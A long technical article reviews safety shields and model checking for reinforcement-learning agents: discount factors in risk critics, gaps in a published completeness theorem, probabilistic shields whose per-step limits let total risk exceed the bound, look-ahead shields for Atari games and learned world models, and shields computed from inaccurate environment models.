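The discount factor γ partly determines how close to a wall the agent must be before the critic flags it. *Recovery RL* plots its critic for the navigation tasks and finds that with a higher γ, the estimate rises more gradually as the agent approaches an obstacle, so the critic detects danger earlier. If a collision counts as 1 and is certain to happen in k steps, the estimate is γ^k. With a threshold of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the critic flags the agent up to six steps before the collision, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53. With γ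 = 0.7, it flags the agent only one step before. Two teams could therefore test the same agent and get different counts because they trained their critics with different discount factors.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of state. In a safe state the shield allows every action, and in a critical state it allows only those below the risk threshold. In a dangerous state every action exceeds the threshold, but nothing has gone wrong yet. Only an unsafe state is a violation. The search by Le and colleagues groups all high-risk situations together, including critical states in which a safe alternative still exists. A developer would want to know about each of these, but the remedies differ, because a critical state calls for a better choice of action, whereas in a dangerous state the shield has intervened too late.

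The order of steps in the algorithm raises another doubt. The search queries the critic before the simulator carries out any action, so it can record a violation on the first estimate without simulating any movement. The formula for altering states does not keep the result within what the environment allows, so an altered state could place the agent inside a wall or at a point it can never reach from the start. The main text does not describe a check for this.

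The critic is also likely to be least reliable on the states the search produces, because the alterations push those states away from the recorded data. A neural network's estimate for an unfamiliar input may be far too high or far too low. Some of the 120 violations that remain across the two tasks could be real failures that no recording contained, and others could be the critic's errors.

The main text reports no repeated runs and no error bars. If the 100 episodes in Maze were independent trials, a count of 63 would have a 95% interval of roughly 53 to 73, and the fall from 94 to 63 would be far too large to explain by chance. The interval for the 57 violations in Navigation2 is roughly 47 to 67, so chance could explain the difference between the two tasks. But the trials may not be independent, because many of the riskiest recorded states could lie close together, beside the same wall.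 These intervals also leave out the variation from retraining the agent, the critic and the fallback policy.

The paper refers readers to appendices for the thresholds and full tables, but those appendices are missing from the posted preprint. Without the values of α, ε and the node threshold, readers can't tell which of the interpretations above applies, and anyone rebuilding the experiment would have to choose their own values.

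Storm's counts are open to a similar objection. Suppose a node merges positions on the left and right of a pillar. In the recordings, the agent arrives on the left and continues to the goal, or arrives on the right and hits a wall. The graph then contains a spurious counterexample, a path that arrives on the left and hits the wall, though no run could follow it. Vinzent (2023) explains that when a method uses a sound abstraction, the policy is proven safe if there is no unsafe path, but an unsafe path proves it unsafe only if the path isn't spurious. Those methods test each unsafe path they find, and if it is spurious, they split the nodes responsible and search again.

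*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends this to probabilistic systems, where refinement is much more complex because spurious counterexamples can arise in several ways. Le and colleagues don't describe a test for spurious counterexamples, so some of the 5 to 11 violations that Storm found without the shield may not have been real. If so, their disappearance is weak evidence about the shield's effect.

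### The completeness theorem and its assumptions

Le and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee that model checking and the search together will miss few violations. It takes the form of a PAC guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and a result of this type promises a small error with high probability. The theorem reads:

`P( there is a run τ of π_task that violates safety and is not in V_found ) ≤ δ`

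Here, π_task is the main policy and V_found is the set of violations that Storm and the search detect. The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Soundness of the abstraction.** Every unsafe run in the real environment either appears in the graph or begins in a node flagged as high-risk.
- **Accuracy of the critic.** For every state and action, the critic's estimate differs from the true risk by at most ε_r.
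- **Coverage of the uncertainty estimate.** The encoders assign high uncertainty to states and actions unlike the recorded data, and fail to do so with probability at most δ.

The proof sketch has two cases. If an unsafe run appears in the graph, Storm detects it. If the run starts in a part of the environment that the graph doesn't represent, the encoders flag that part as uncertain with probability at least 1 − δ, the search explores it, and the critic identifies the danger.

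The soundness assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. It holds that every unsafe run is either in the graph, where Storm is supposed to find it, or reachable from a state flagged as high-risk, where the search is supposed to start. It then remains only to show that each method finds the runs within its reach. The assumption also conflicts with the reason for the search, which is that the graph may omit critical transitions. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows that justifying the assumption would require a model of how the agent and its environment behave and an abstraction that provably covers it.

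The proof has gaps even if all three assumptions hold. Storm reports a counterexample only when the formula fails, so it does not report every unsafe path in the graph. For example, a formula that requires a 95% probability of arriving safely still holds if an unsafe path has a probability of 2% and all other runs reach the goal. Storm would report no counterexample in this case, but according to the proof sketch, it would detect the unsafe path.

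The guarantee also does not depend on how long the search runs. The number of starting points and the limit on alterations appear in the algorithm but not in the bound, so the bound would be the same for a search limited to one episode as for one limited to 100. The proof also relies on the assumption that high uncertainty leads the search to explore a region. In the algorithm, however, the search begins only from recorded states with high risk, and high uncertainty only makes it stop altering the current state.

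The search can also miss a risk above its threshold when the critic's error is within the bound ε_r. If the true risk is 0.4 and ε_r is 0.15, the estimate may be as low as 0.25, and a search with a threshold of 0.3 will record nothing. The critic is guaranteed to raise an alarm only when the true risk exceeds the threshold by more than ε_r. Le and colleagues do not estimate ε_r or δ for their trained networks, so the theorem provides no numerical guarantee for any of the three tasks.

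Finally, the theorem covers only the main policy, not the shielded policy, where the results from Storm and the search differed most. Extending it to the shielded policy would require a graph that covers the fallback policy's behaviour and a critic that predicts the risk of continuing with the shield on. The existing critic predicts the risk of continuing with the main policy alone.

### What the authors' advice requires

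Le and colleagues advise searching for failures even after the model checker reports none. This advice does not depend on the theorem or on the size of the counts. It requires only that the graph be incomplete, which they acknowledge, and the KMeans comparison supports them.

The stronger claim, that shielded agents passed while real violations remained, holds only if at least one recorded violation is genuine. If one in twenty were, there would be about three collisions in Maze and about three in Navigation2. It seems likely that at least one is genuine, because the search starts from states the agent did visit and nobody has shown the fallback policy to be reliable. This is still an inference, because none of the recorded violations has been confirmed as a collision.

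A team with the trained agents could check with little effort how often the 120 recorded violations lead to collisions. They would discard any state that the agent cannot reach, run the shielded policy from the others and count how often it hits something. The team could also test the explanations for why Storm reported no violations by changing one thing at a time: recording ten times as many runs, labelling each node by its most dangerous state instead of the average, and marking nodes as unsafe from actual collisions instead of the critic's estimates. If Storm began to report violations after only one of these changes, that would point to the cause.

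## A shield that approves every step while total risk exceeds the limit

Storm passed the two shielded agents, but these results were doubtful because the graph came from recordings and a learned critic labelled its nodes. A shield can also allow too many violations when its model is exact and it learns nothing from data. Probabilistic shields, which tolerate a small risk, can do this because limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run.

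### How a probabilistic shield judges an action

An absolute shield guards against every possible failure, however unlikely. Könighofer and colleagues point out that sensors and actuators occasionally fail. Ignoring this is too optimistic, but assuming that they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. A probabilistic shield therefore keeps the probabilities in the MDP and sets a limit ε. It allows an action if, afterwards, the agent can still keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below ε.

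Let x_h(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from state s within h steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For any other state, x_0(s) is 0, and longer horizons follow from shorter ones:

`x_h(s) = min over a of [ sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) · x_(h−1)(s') ]`

P(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s'. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the sum inside the brackets as the risk of a single action. In the drone's cell 4A, with p = 0.95 and a horizon of one step, flying north has a risk of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. A shield with a limit of 0.05 allows the move, and one with a limit of 0.03 blocks it.

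Designers usually choose a finite horizon, such as the length of the mission or the expected battery life. Without one, an event that is unlikely at each step may eventually become almost certain, and the shield would be nearly as strict as an absolute one. An unbounded horizon also makes the calculation harder. Applying the equation repeatedly gives estimates that approach the true minimum from below, so stopping early can underestimate the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead uses variants of the algorithm that return an upper bound.

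The equation takes the minimum over actions at every future step, so it assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action. The shield does not require the agent to do so.

### Four steps with a risk of 0.1 each

Könighofer and colleagues show the consequence with a small example. An agent passes through four states in a row and chooses action A or B in each. A always leads safely to the next state. B leads there with probability 0.9 and to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification limits the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps to 0.1.

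Since A carries no risk, the minimum risk is 0 in all four states. The risk of B in the first state is

`0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1`

This equals the limit, so the shield allows B. The shield keeps no record of earlier risks, so it repeats the same calculation in the other three states and allows B there too. A policy that takes B every time reaches a bad state with probability

`1 − 0.9^4 = 0.3439`

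This is more than three times the limit. Taking B twice gives a total risk of 0.19. A policy with fixed choices meets the specification only if it takes B at most once. A policy that chooses at random meets it if it takes B at most about 26% of the time in each state. The shield enforces neither condition. If B earned more reward than A, an agent would learn to take B at every step, and the shield would never intervene.

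### Two checks with opposite results

The shield's calculation corresponds to this query on the MDP:

`Pmin=? [ F<=4 "bad" ]`

The query on the MDP returns 0, which is below the limit. If we fix the policy that always takes B and check the Markov chain it induces under the shield, the result is 0.3439 and the specification fails. Both results are correct, because the MDP query shows that the agent could act safely, while the check on the chain gives the risk of what it actually does.

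A developer can also check every policy the shield permits by deleting the blocked actions from the MDP and computing the highest probability, `Pmax`, instead of the lowest. In this example the result is again 0.3439, because the shield blocks nothing. A result of 0.1 or less would show, before any training, that no policy acting through the shield could exceed the limit.

Unlike in the experiment by Le and colleagues, model checking exposes the problem here if the developer checks the shielded policy. A falsifier would help less, because the specification allows some failures and limits only how often they occur. In 100 ordinary runs, the policy that always takes B would fail about 34 times, while a policy exactly at the limit would fail about 10 times.

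Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, ran this kind of check on four models: a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two drone-delivery grids, and a power-management problem in which a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. For each model they used a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and a random agent, with three limits each. One of the shields they tested judges each step separately and blocks an action only if it adds more than a set amount to the minimum risk. They model-checked the Markov chain induced by each agent under this shield.

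The shielded agents exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the power-management model, the greedy agent had a failure probability of 0.479 without a shield. Adding the shield did not change this at limits of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2, because the shield allowed every action the agent chose. A stricter setting would have blocked more actions, but Heck and colleagues describe the setting as hard to tune.

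### What it costs to limit the total risk

A permissive policy offers the agent a set of actions, and any way of choosing among them satisfies the specification. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) formalises this as a "multi-strategy" and aims for one that forbids as little as possible. In the four-step example, a permissive policy with memory can offer B until the agent has taken it once. If the agent survives, the policy offers only A from then on.

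Könighofer and colleagues object that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they block actions because of earlier risks that did no harm. The objection is reasonable if only future danger matters. But if the limit covers the whole run, the shield has to keep track of past risks too, including those the agent happened to survive.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep track of risk by adding a remaining allowance q to each state. When the agent acts, it also decides how much allowance each possible next state will receive, subject to

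`sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) · q(s') ≤ q(s)`

Each state's allowance must be at least its minimum risk, so an unsafe state always needs an allowance of 1. In the four-step example, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.1. Taking B uses all of it, because B has a 0.1 chance of reaching an unsafe state and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The next safe state therefore gets 0, and the agent can't take B again. With a limit of 0.2, the first B would leave (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.111, which is enough for a second B but not a third. Two Bs have a total risk of 0.19, which is within that limit.

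They prove that every policy that bases its choices on the current state and allowance stays within the limit, both during and after training. However, the agent has to learn a larger problem because it chooses allowances as well as actions, and the method requires known transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends shielding to models that give a set of possible probabilities instead of exact ones.

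Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that uses only the agent's history and current choice cannot, in general, both keep every policy within the limit and avoid interfering with safe policies. Their example amounts to a coin flip that sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms satisfies the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent chooses the fatal action in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right one. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, the total risk can reach 1. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy. The allowances avoid this problem because the agent has to divide its risk between the rooms before the coin flip.

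Heck and colleagues instead give up on allowing every safe policy. They begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions and then go through a log of the agent's decisions. They add a decision to the allowed list only if the worst policy that the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The order matters, because in the coin-flip example the room that comes first in the log gets its risky action and the other does not. The shields in their tests used logs of a million steps. These are the results for the greedy agent with a limit of 0.2:

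| Model | Failure probability, no shield | Failure probability, step-by-step shield | Failure probability, log-based shield | Actions allowed, absolute shield | Actions allowed, step-by-step shield | Actions allowed, log-based shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 73.5% | 96.8% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.097 | 77.1% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Drone, smaller grid | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 20.7% | 100% | 65.6% |
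| Drone, larger grid | 0.912 | 0.139 | 0.200 | 16.0% | 91.5% | 74.3% |

The absolute shield kept the failure probability at 0 in all four models, but in the corridor it blocked 98% of the greedy agent's choices, even though that agent was within the limit without a shield. The log-based shield stayed within the limit in every model and usually allowed far more actions than the absolute one. In the larger drone grid, however, the step-by-step shield allowed more actions than the log-based shield and had a lower failure probability, although it could not guarantee this in advance.

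The relative threshold is an older approach. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, first posted in 2018, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action a if

`δ · risk(s, a) ≤ min over a' of risk(s, a')`

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions that are at most twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action is always allowed, so the shield never blocks every action, which a fixed limit can do. But the rule tolerates more risk in situations that are already dangerous. If the safest action has a risk of 0.01, the shield allows up to 0.02, and if it has a risk of 0.4, the shield allows up to 0.8. In the four-step example, the shield blocks B everywhere for any δ above 0, because A has no risk.

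Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a series of bad choices could still violate safety with high probability. They considered a stricter rule that applies a fixed limit and assumes the agent will make the worst choices from then on, but warned that it could leave the agent with no permitted action. In the four-step example, the rule blocks even A in the first state, because taking B in the three remaining states would carry a risk of 0.271. The agent therefore cannot act in the first state, although always taking A would be safe.

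### The violations that remained in two demonstrations

Könighofer and colleagues tested probabilistic shields on a drone that delivers a package between buildings. Each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. They trained one agent without a shield and others with pre-shields that had a horizon of 20 steps and risk limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The unshielded drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap near the buildings. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them. With a limit of 0, it flew around them and earned less reward. The agents whose shields allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one with a limit of 0.

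Lower limits led to fewer collisions during training, but the article shows the counts only as curves. It also doesn't give the failure probability of the finished policies, so readers can't tell whether it stayed below 0.03 or 0.05. The shield doesn't guarantee that it would. If the drone could take a 5% risk at each of 20 steps and always had a safe alternative afterwards, the shield would permit a total risk of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The real figure is probably much lower, since the drone is next to a building for only part of its route. The shield also restarts its horizon at every step, so it never evaluates a flight longer than 20 steps as a whole.

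The slippery-cliff experiment by Pranger and Könighofer has no finite horizon. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal without falling into lava, and on slippery tiles it has a 10% chance of sliding north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. The shields had thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and results were averaged over five training runs. Both shields kept the agent at a distance from the lava and helped it earn a high reward early. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training. The paper reports that the shielded agents still committed a small number of violations, which it plots without giving exact counts.

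An inaccurate model probably did not cause these violations, because the software generates the shield's model directly from the environment. Some violations are expected with any threshold above zero, since each allowed action may carry a small risk, and these risks can add up over a run. An agent that took a risk of 0.001 about 700 times would have an even chance of ending in the lava. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones, which may still be dangerous. The published results do not separate these causes.

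Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. The shields do enforce it for the risk of each action, assuming the agent then continues as safely as possible, but not for the total risk of the policy it learns. When the threshold is zero and the horizon is unbounded, the guarantee also covers total risk, because each allowed action leads only to states from which the agent can avoid harm with certainty, so no risk can build up. In a second experiment, Pranger and Könighofer used a threshold of zero against an adversary that tries to catch the agent, and the shielded agent learned to reach the goal while persistently avoiding capture.

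## Atari agents with a shield that looks a few steps ahead

The probabilistic shields above start from a complete list of states and transition probabilities. Nobody has such a list for an Atari game. The game runs inside an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 console, and the console's 128 bytes of memory can hold 2^1,024 different combinations. But an emulator can save its state, play ahead and return to the saved state. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, used an emulator to model-check trained agents and to build a shield that simulates the next few moves before allowing one. They checked the same agents with and without the shield, so their study can show whether shielding by itself makes a model checker miss violations.

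### Checking an agent by playing out every game

The full paper defines 43 safety properties for 30 games (the shorter conference version has 42 for 31). Each property has a function that labels every moment of play as safe or unsafe. Some functions read the counter of remaining lives. Others track the score, as in Boxing, where the agent is knocked out once its opponent has landed 100 hits. Others check for particular colours at particular places on the screen, for example to detect an overheated weapon in the shooting game Assault. According to the paper, these pixel-based labels are the most prone to mistakes.

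They call a property minimal if an agent acting at random satisfies it more than half the time. A shallow property, such as not letting the weapon overheat, requires little or no planning. The remaining properties are difficult, and most require the agent never to lose a life.

Explicit-state model checking visits concrete states one by one, without merging any. It is feasible here because the games are deterministic once they have started, and a trained agent always chooses the same action in the same state. The only randomness Giacobbe and colleagues allowed was in the length of the delay before the agent takes over. The 30 possible delays give 30 starting states, and each leads to exactly one trace, or complete run of the game. Playing out all 30 therefore visits every state the agent can reach.

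A pass is a proof for those 30 starts, provided the labels are right. It doesn't cover other common sources of randomness, such as "sticky actions", where at each frame the emulator may repeat the previous action, often with 25% probability. With two possible outcomes per frame, 100 frames allow up to 2^100 traces.

The full paper reports 301 checks, testing 43 properties on agents from each of seven learning algorithms. The agents passed 72. All agents violated 24 of the properties, including one shallow one, and all agents satisfied only four. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (the correlation was 0.69), but no algorithm produced an agent that was safe in even half of its traces.

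### The shield and the violations that remained

The shield has a horizon of H steps and works as follows:

1. Save the state and simulate the agent's own choices for H steps. If every state on the way is safe, let the agent act.
2. Otherwise, return to the saved state and try other sequences of actions until one stays safe for H steps.
3. Among the actions that can begin such a sequence, take the one that the agent ranks highest.
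4. If no sequence stays safe, let the agent's original choice through.

The shield allows any action that has at least one safe continuation. The conference version describes a stricter rule, in which every continuation must be safe. The shield has no fallback policy, so in step 4 it stops looking for a safe action. It works on agents that have already been trained, and the paper uses a horizon of five steps.

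The conference paper and its poster give these results for six agents:

| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Properties that all six agents satisfy | 4 of 42 | 9 of 42 |
| Properties that no agent satisfies | 24 of 42 | 22 of 42 |
| Shallow properties that all six agents satisfy | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average share of safe traces, for each shallow property | 5%, 20%, 40%, 86% | 100% for all four |

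The shield eliminated every violation of the shallow properties without retraining. Giacobbe and colleagues list these as overheating in Assault, stepping out of bounds in the basketball game Double Dunk, running out of fuel in Gravitar and surfacing too early in the submarine game Seaquest. The shield was much less effective on the difficult properties. For 33 of the 42 properties, at least one shielded agent still committed violations, and for 22, all six did.

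The full paper breaks the results down for two agents. The first used DQN, an early deep RL algorithm, and had no safe trace for 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the shield. The second used IQN, the algorithm whose unshielded agent had the most safe traces, and had none for 21 properties, with or without the shield. This standard is harsh because a trace fails if the agent loses one life at any point in the game, even if the shield helped it survive ten times as long.

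The same check covered the shielded and unshielded agents, running 30 starts for each property and recording every violation. The published code, *bounded-prescience*, runs both through one script, with the depth of the shield as an option. Shielding alone therefore does not prevent a model checker from finding violations. The checker found the remaining ones here because it ran the shielded policy in the emulator itself, whereas in the experiment by Le and colleagues, Storm checked a graph built from recordings.

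The shield and the checker also shared their safety labels, much as the shield and Storm shared a critic in that experiment. Sharing labels didn't guarantee a pass, because the shield applies them only five steps ahead while the checker applies them until the game ends. But neither would detect a mistake in the labels themselves.

The method would not work in Maze or Navigation2. Those agents can be at any position and move partly at random, so no finite set of runs covers everything they can do.

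### Why a safe five steps can lead to certain failure

A conveyor belt illustrates the weakness of a limited horizon. Suppose the belt has five cells and ends in a pool of acid. Once the agent is on it, the belt carries it one cell further at each step, whatever action it takes. The agent stands next to the first cell and proposes to step on.

With H = 5, the shield simulates five steps. The first takes the agent onto cell 1 and the other four take it to cell 5. All five cells are safe, so the shield allows the move. At the next step it simulates five more and finds that every sequence ends in the acid. By then it can no longer prevent the fall, which comes six steps after the decision that caused it. A horizon of six would have blocked the first step, but for any H, a belt of H cells leads to a failure at step H + 1 that the shield detects one step too late.

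An absolute shield doesn't have this problem, because it works backwards from the acid and marks the whole belt as dangerous, however long it is. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes such a shield as similar to one with an infinite horizon. But an absolute shield requires a model of the environment, which the emulator was meant to replace.

The number of action sequences the shield may have to try grows exponentially with the horizon H, since n actions allow up to n^H sequences. For six actions, that is 7,776 sequences at H = 5 and about 60 million at H = 10. The shield rarely needs to try them all, because the agent's own choices are usually safe for the next few steps. In dangerous states, however, it may have to rule out every sequence. Giacobbe and colleagues mention the rule in Bowling against missing all the pins, which would require the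 shield to look hundreds of frames ahead. Even with two actions, 100 frames would mean about 10^30 sequences.

### Replacing the emulator with a learned model

Outside a computer game, an agent can't return to a saved state and try again, so He and colleagues let the shield simulate the future in a world model, a neural network that learns from experience to predict what happens next. They call this latent shielding because the network predicts in its compact internal (latent) representation instead of in screen images. They built it on Dreamer, an agent that already learns a world model for its own training.

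The shield samples a few futures in which the agent follows its current policy, possibly with added noise. A second learned component labels each predicted state as safe or unsafe. If the share of futures containing an unsafe state exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions. If none looks safe, it acts at random.

Sampling introduces error even when the world model is perfect. For one task, the shield is set to sample ten futures with a threshold of 0.15, so it intervenes only if at least two are unsafe. An action with a true risk of 0.3 produces fewer than two unsafe futures 15% of the time, and the shield then lets the action through.

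He and colleagues tested the shield on two tasks, averaging over five trained agents for each. In the grid task, the agent collects targets and must avoid red squares on a map that is either fixed or newly generated. In the other task, a car should stop as close as possible to a cliff edge, but at each step the controls may stick and repeat the previous action. The emulator-style shield in the table uses the real simulator, as Giacobbe and colleagues' shield did.

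| Task | Violations per test episode: no shield | Latent shield | Emulator-style shield | Violations in training: no shield | Latent shield | Emulator-style shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Generated grids | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 | 58.2 | 24.0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 157.6 | 91.8 | 80.4 |

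In the grids, trained agents committed about a seventh as many violations with the latent shield, but the shield prevented only 8% of violations during training on generated grids. This is partly unavoidable, since the network has to be trained on unsafe states before it can recognise them. Agents using the shield with access to the simulator committed no violations in either grid, but they earned a lower reward. Even that shield let the car go over the cliff when the controls could stick, because it couldn't use the simulator to predict which steps would go wrong.

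He and colleagues acknowledge that latent shielding does not guarantee safety in the real environment. It satisfies an approximate version of safety over H steps in the learned model, and how well this carries over to the real environment depends on how faithful the model is.

### Critics that look beyond the horizon

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, returned to Atari with a learned model and tried to solve the conveyor-belt problem. Their shield uses the model to simulate 15 steps. A safety critic, which plays the same role as the risk critic of Le and colleagues, then estimates the expected cost of continuing from the last simulated state. This is meant to extend the look-ahead to 30 steps, or two seconds of play. If the predicted danger is too high, a learned fallback policy takes over.

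The critic should recognise a belt whose end lies beyond the imagined steps, since failure there is certain. It helps much less when failure is only likely. The shield counts an imagined future as safe if its estimated cost is below γ^(T−1) · C, where C is the cost of a violation, T is 30 and γ is 0.999, which gives a threshold of about 0.97 C. A future that is safe for 15 steps and then has a 50% chance of failure has an expected cost of about 0.5 C, so the shield counts it as safe.

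The method comes with a guarantee about sampling. If the shield could sample from the true environment, its estimate of the probability of staying safe would be within d of the correct value, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the number of samples m satisfies

`m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2d²)`

For d = 0.09 and δ = 0.1, this requires 185 samples, and Goodall and Belardinelli used 512. They wanted the agent to stay safe with probability at least 0.9, so they added the margin of 0.09 and let the main policy act only if at least 99% of the imagined futures were safe. But the shield samples from the learned model, and Goodall and Belardinelli left a bound for that case to future work.

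Goodall and Belardinelli trained one agent with the shield and one without in each of two Atari games, and counted violations during training. With the shield, violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. The best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504 in Assault but fell from 11,400 to 7,040 in Seaquest. They trained each agent only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance, and they call the results preliminary.

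### A guarantee for the learned model

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) developed the method into a general framework, on the implicit assumption that the policy with the highest reward is also safe. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, dropped that assumption and extended the framework to robots that move continuously. They also supplied a bound for the learned model. It requires that in every state s, the true distribution over next states, P, and the learned one, P̂, satisfy

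`KL( P(· | s) ‖ P̂(· | s) ) ≤ d² / (2n²)`

where n is the number of steps that the shield looks ahead. The number of samples also has to be four times as large as before:

`m ≥ (2/d²) · ln(2/δ)`

The proof splits the permitted error d in half. By a known inequality, the KL condition ensures that the two models' probabilities for any event in a single step differ by at most d/(2n). Over n steps, these differences add up to at most d/2. The larger number of samples keeps the sampling error within the other half.

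The condition is very strict. With the earlier Atari settings, d = 0.09 and n = 30, the KL divergence may not exceed 0.0000045 in any state, so the learned model's one-step predictions could be wrong by at most 0.15 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and say that it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently. They suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety might be enough, but a cautious agent visits those states least.

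Even if the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the next n steps under the main policy. When the shield intervenes, safety depends on whether the fallback policy has finished learning. The guarantee also restarts at every step, so small risks can add up over a long run, as they can under the risk limits of Pranger and Könighofer.

In tests on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, the plain shield had an additional problem. The main policy kept steering towards the goal through a hazard while the fallback policy kept braking, so the two fought for control. Goodall and Belardinelli responded by giving the main policy a penalty for expected safety costs, and they tried two more elaborate penalties as well. Their comparison agent had a world model and a penalty but no shield. These are the results with the simple penalty, averaged over five training runs:

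| Task | Training frames | Violations in training, penalty only | Violations in training, shield and penalty | Final reward, penalty only | Final reward, shield and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 24,996 | 9,354 | 19.15 | 17.32 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 52,157 | 29,720 | 15.78 | 10.64 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 28,639 | 11,423 | 11.23 | 8.87 |

Violations fell by 43% to 63%, but thousands remained in every task. The two agents used different kinds of penalty, so the shield may not account for the whole reduction.

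Later work addresses the horizon problem in different ways. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues evaluate whole options, which are courses of action lasting several steps. A critic learns from one-step risk signals to estimate the probability that an option will finish safely. They report considerably safer training on navigation tasks than with a shield that evaluates single steps, but the long look-ahead again depends on a learned estimate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli have turned to Gaussian processes, which provide uncertainty estimates with their predictions but scale poorly to many variables.

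In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) retain hard guarantees by limiting themselves to small grid worlds and using a safe simulation of the environment model. They find that short prediction horizons can be sufficient, but their shield looks ahead for a different purpose, which is to find the safe action that leads to the best path.

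## Shields computed from a wrong or estimated model of the environment

Goodall and Belardinelli's bound for their learned model specifies how accurate the model's predictions must be. Most shields have no such accuracy requirement. They are computed from an MDP written by hand or estimated from data, with its probabilities taken as exact. If those probabilities are wrong, a model checker that uses the same MDP will reproduce the shield's error.

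### The same error in the shield and the checker

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a long, safe route or a shortcut along a ledge. Crossing the ledge takes three steps, the robot can't turn back halfway, and at each step it may slip and fall. In the model, the probability of a slip at each step is 0.05, but in the real warehouse it is 0.15. The designer wants the risk of a fall over the whole crossing to be at most 0.2.

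If each step has slip probability q, the probability of a fall within k steps is

`1 − (1 − q)^k`

| Steps | Risk in the model (q = 0.05) | Risk in the warehouse (q = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.386 |
| 5 | 0.226 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.803 |

The shield computes a risk of 0.143 for the three steps and lets the robot onto the ledge. Storm also returns 0.143 for the shielded policy on the same MDP and confirms the property `P<=0.2 [ F "fallen" ]`. Both results are correct for the model, and the 0.2 limit covers the whole crossing, but the robot still falls on 39% of its crossings. A shield with the true slip probability would have sent it the long way round. A search for failures would also underestimate the risk if it ran in a simulator where the robot slips 5% of the time.

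The designer may have estimated 0.05 because of too little testing. If the true probability is 0.15, a 20-step test has an 18% chance of producing at most one slip, and therefore an estimate of 0.05 or lower. More testing would correct this. But the designer may also have tested on a dry floor when the floor in use is wet. The model then lacks a variable for wetness, and 10,000 more dry steps would only make the designer more confident in the wrong number. Both problems can affect any estimated model, including the learned simulators for Atari and a model of sepsis treatment estimated from hospital records.

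### Checking the model while the system runs

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, look for errors in the model at runtime. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, uses models of physical systems such as cars, with a set of permitted control choices and differential equations for the motion that follows. The designer proves in a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, that the permitted choices keep the system safe, and a tool called ModelPlex derives two tests from the verified model:

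- The controller monitor tests whether a proposed action is one of the permitted choices.
- The model monitor tests whether the last observed movement is one that the equations allow.

For example, if a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, it should reach 11 m/s and cover 5.25 metres. If it reaches only 10.6 m/s, the model monitor reports a violation.

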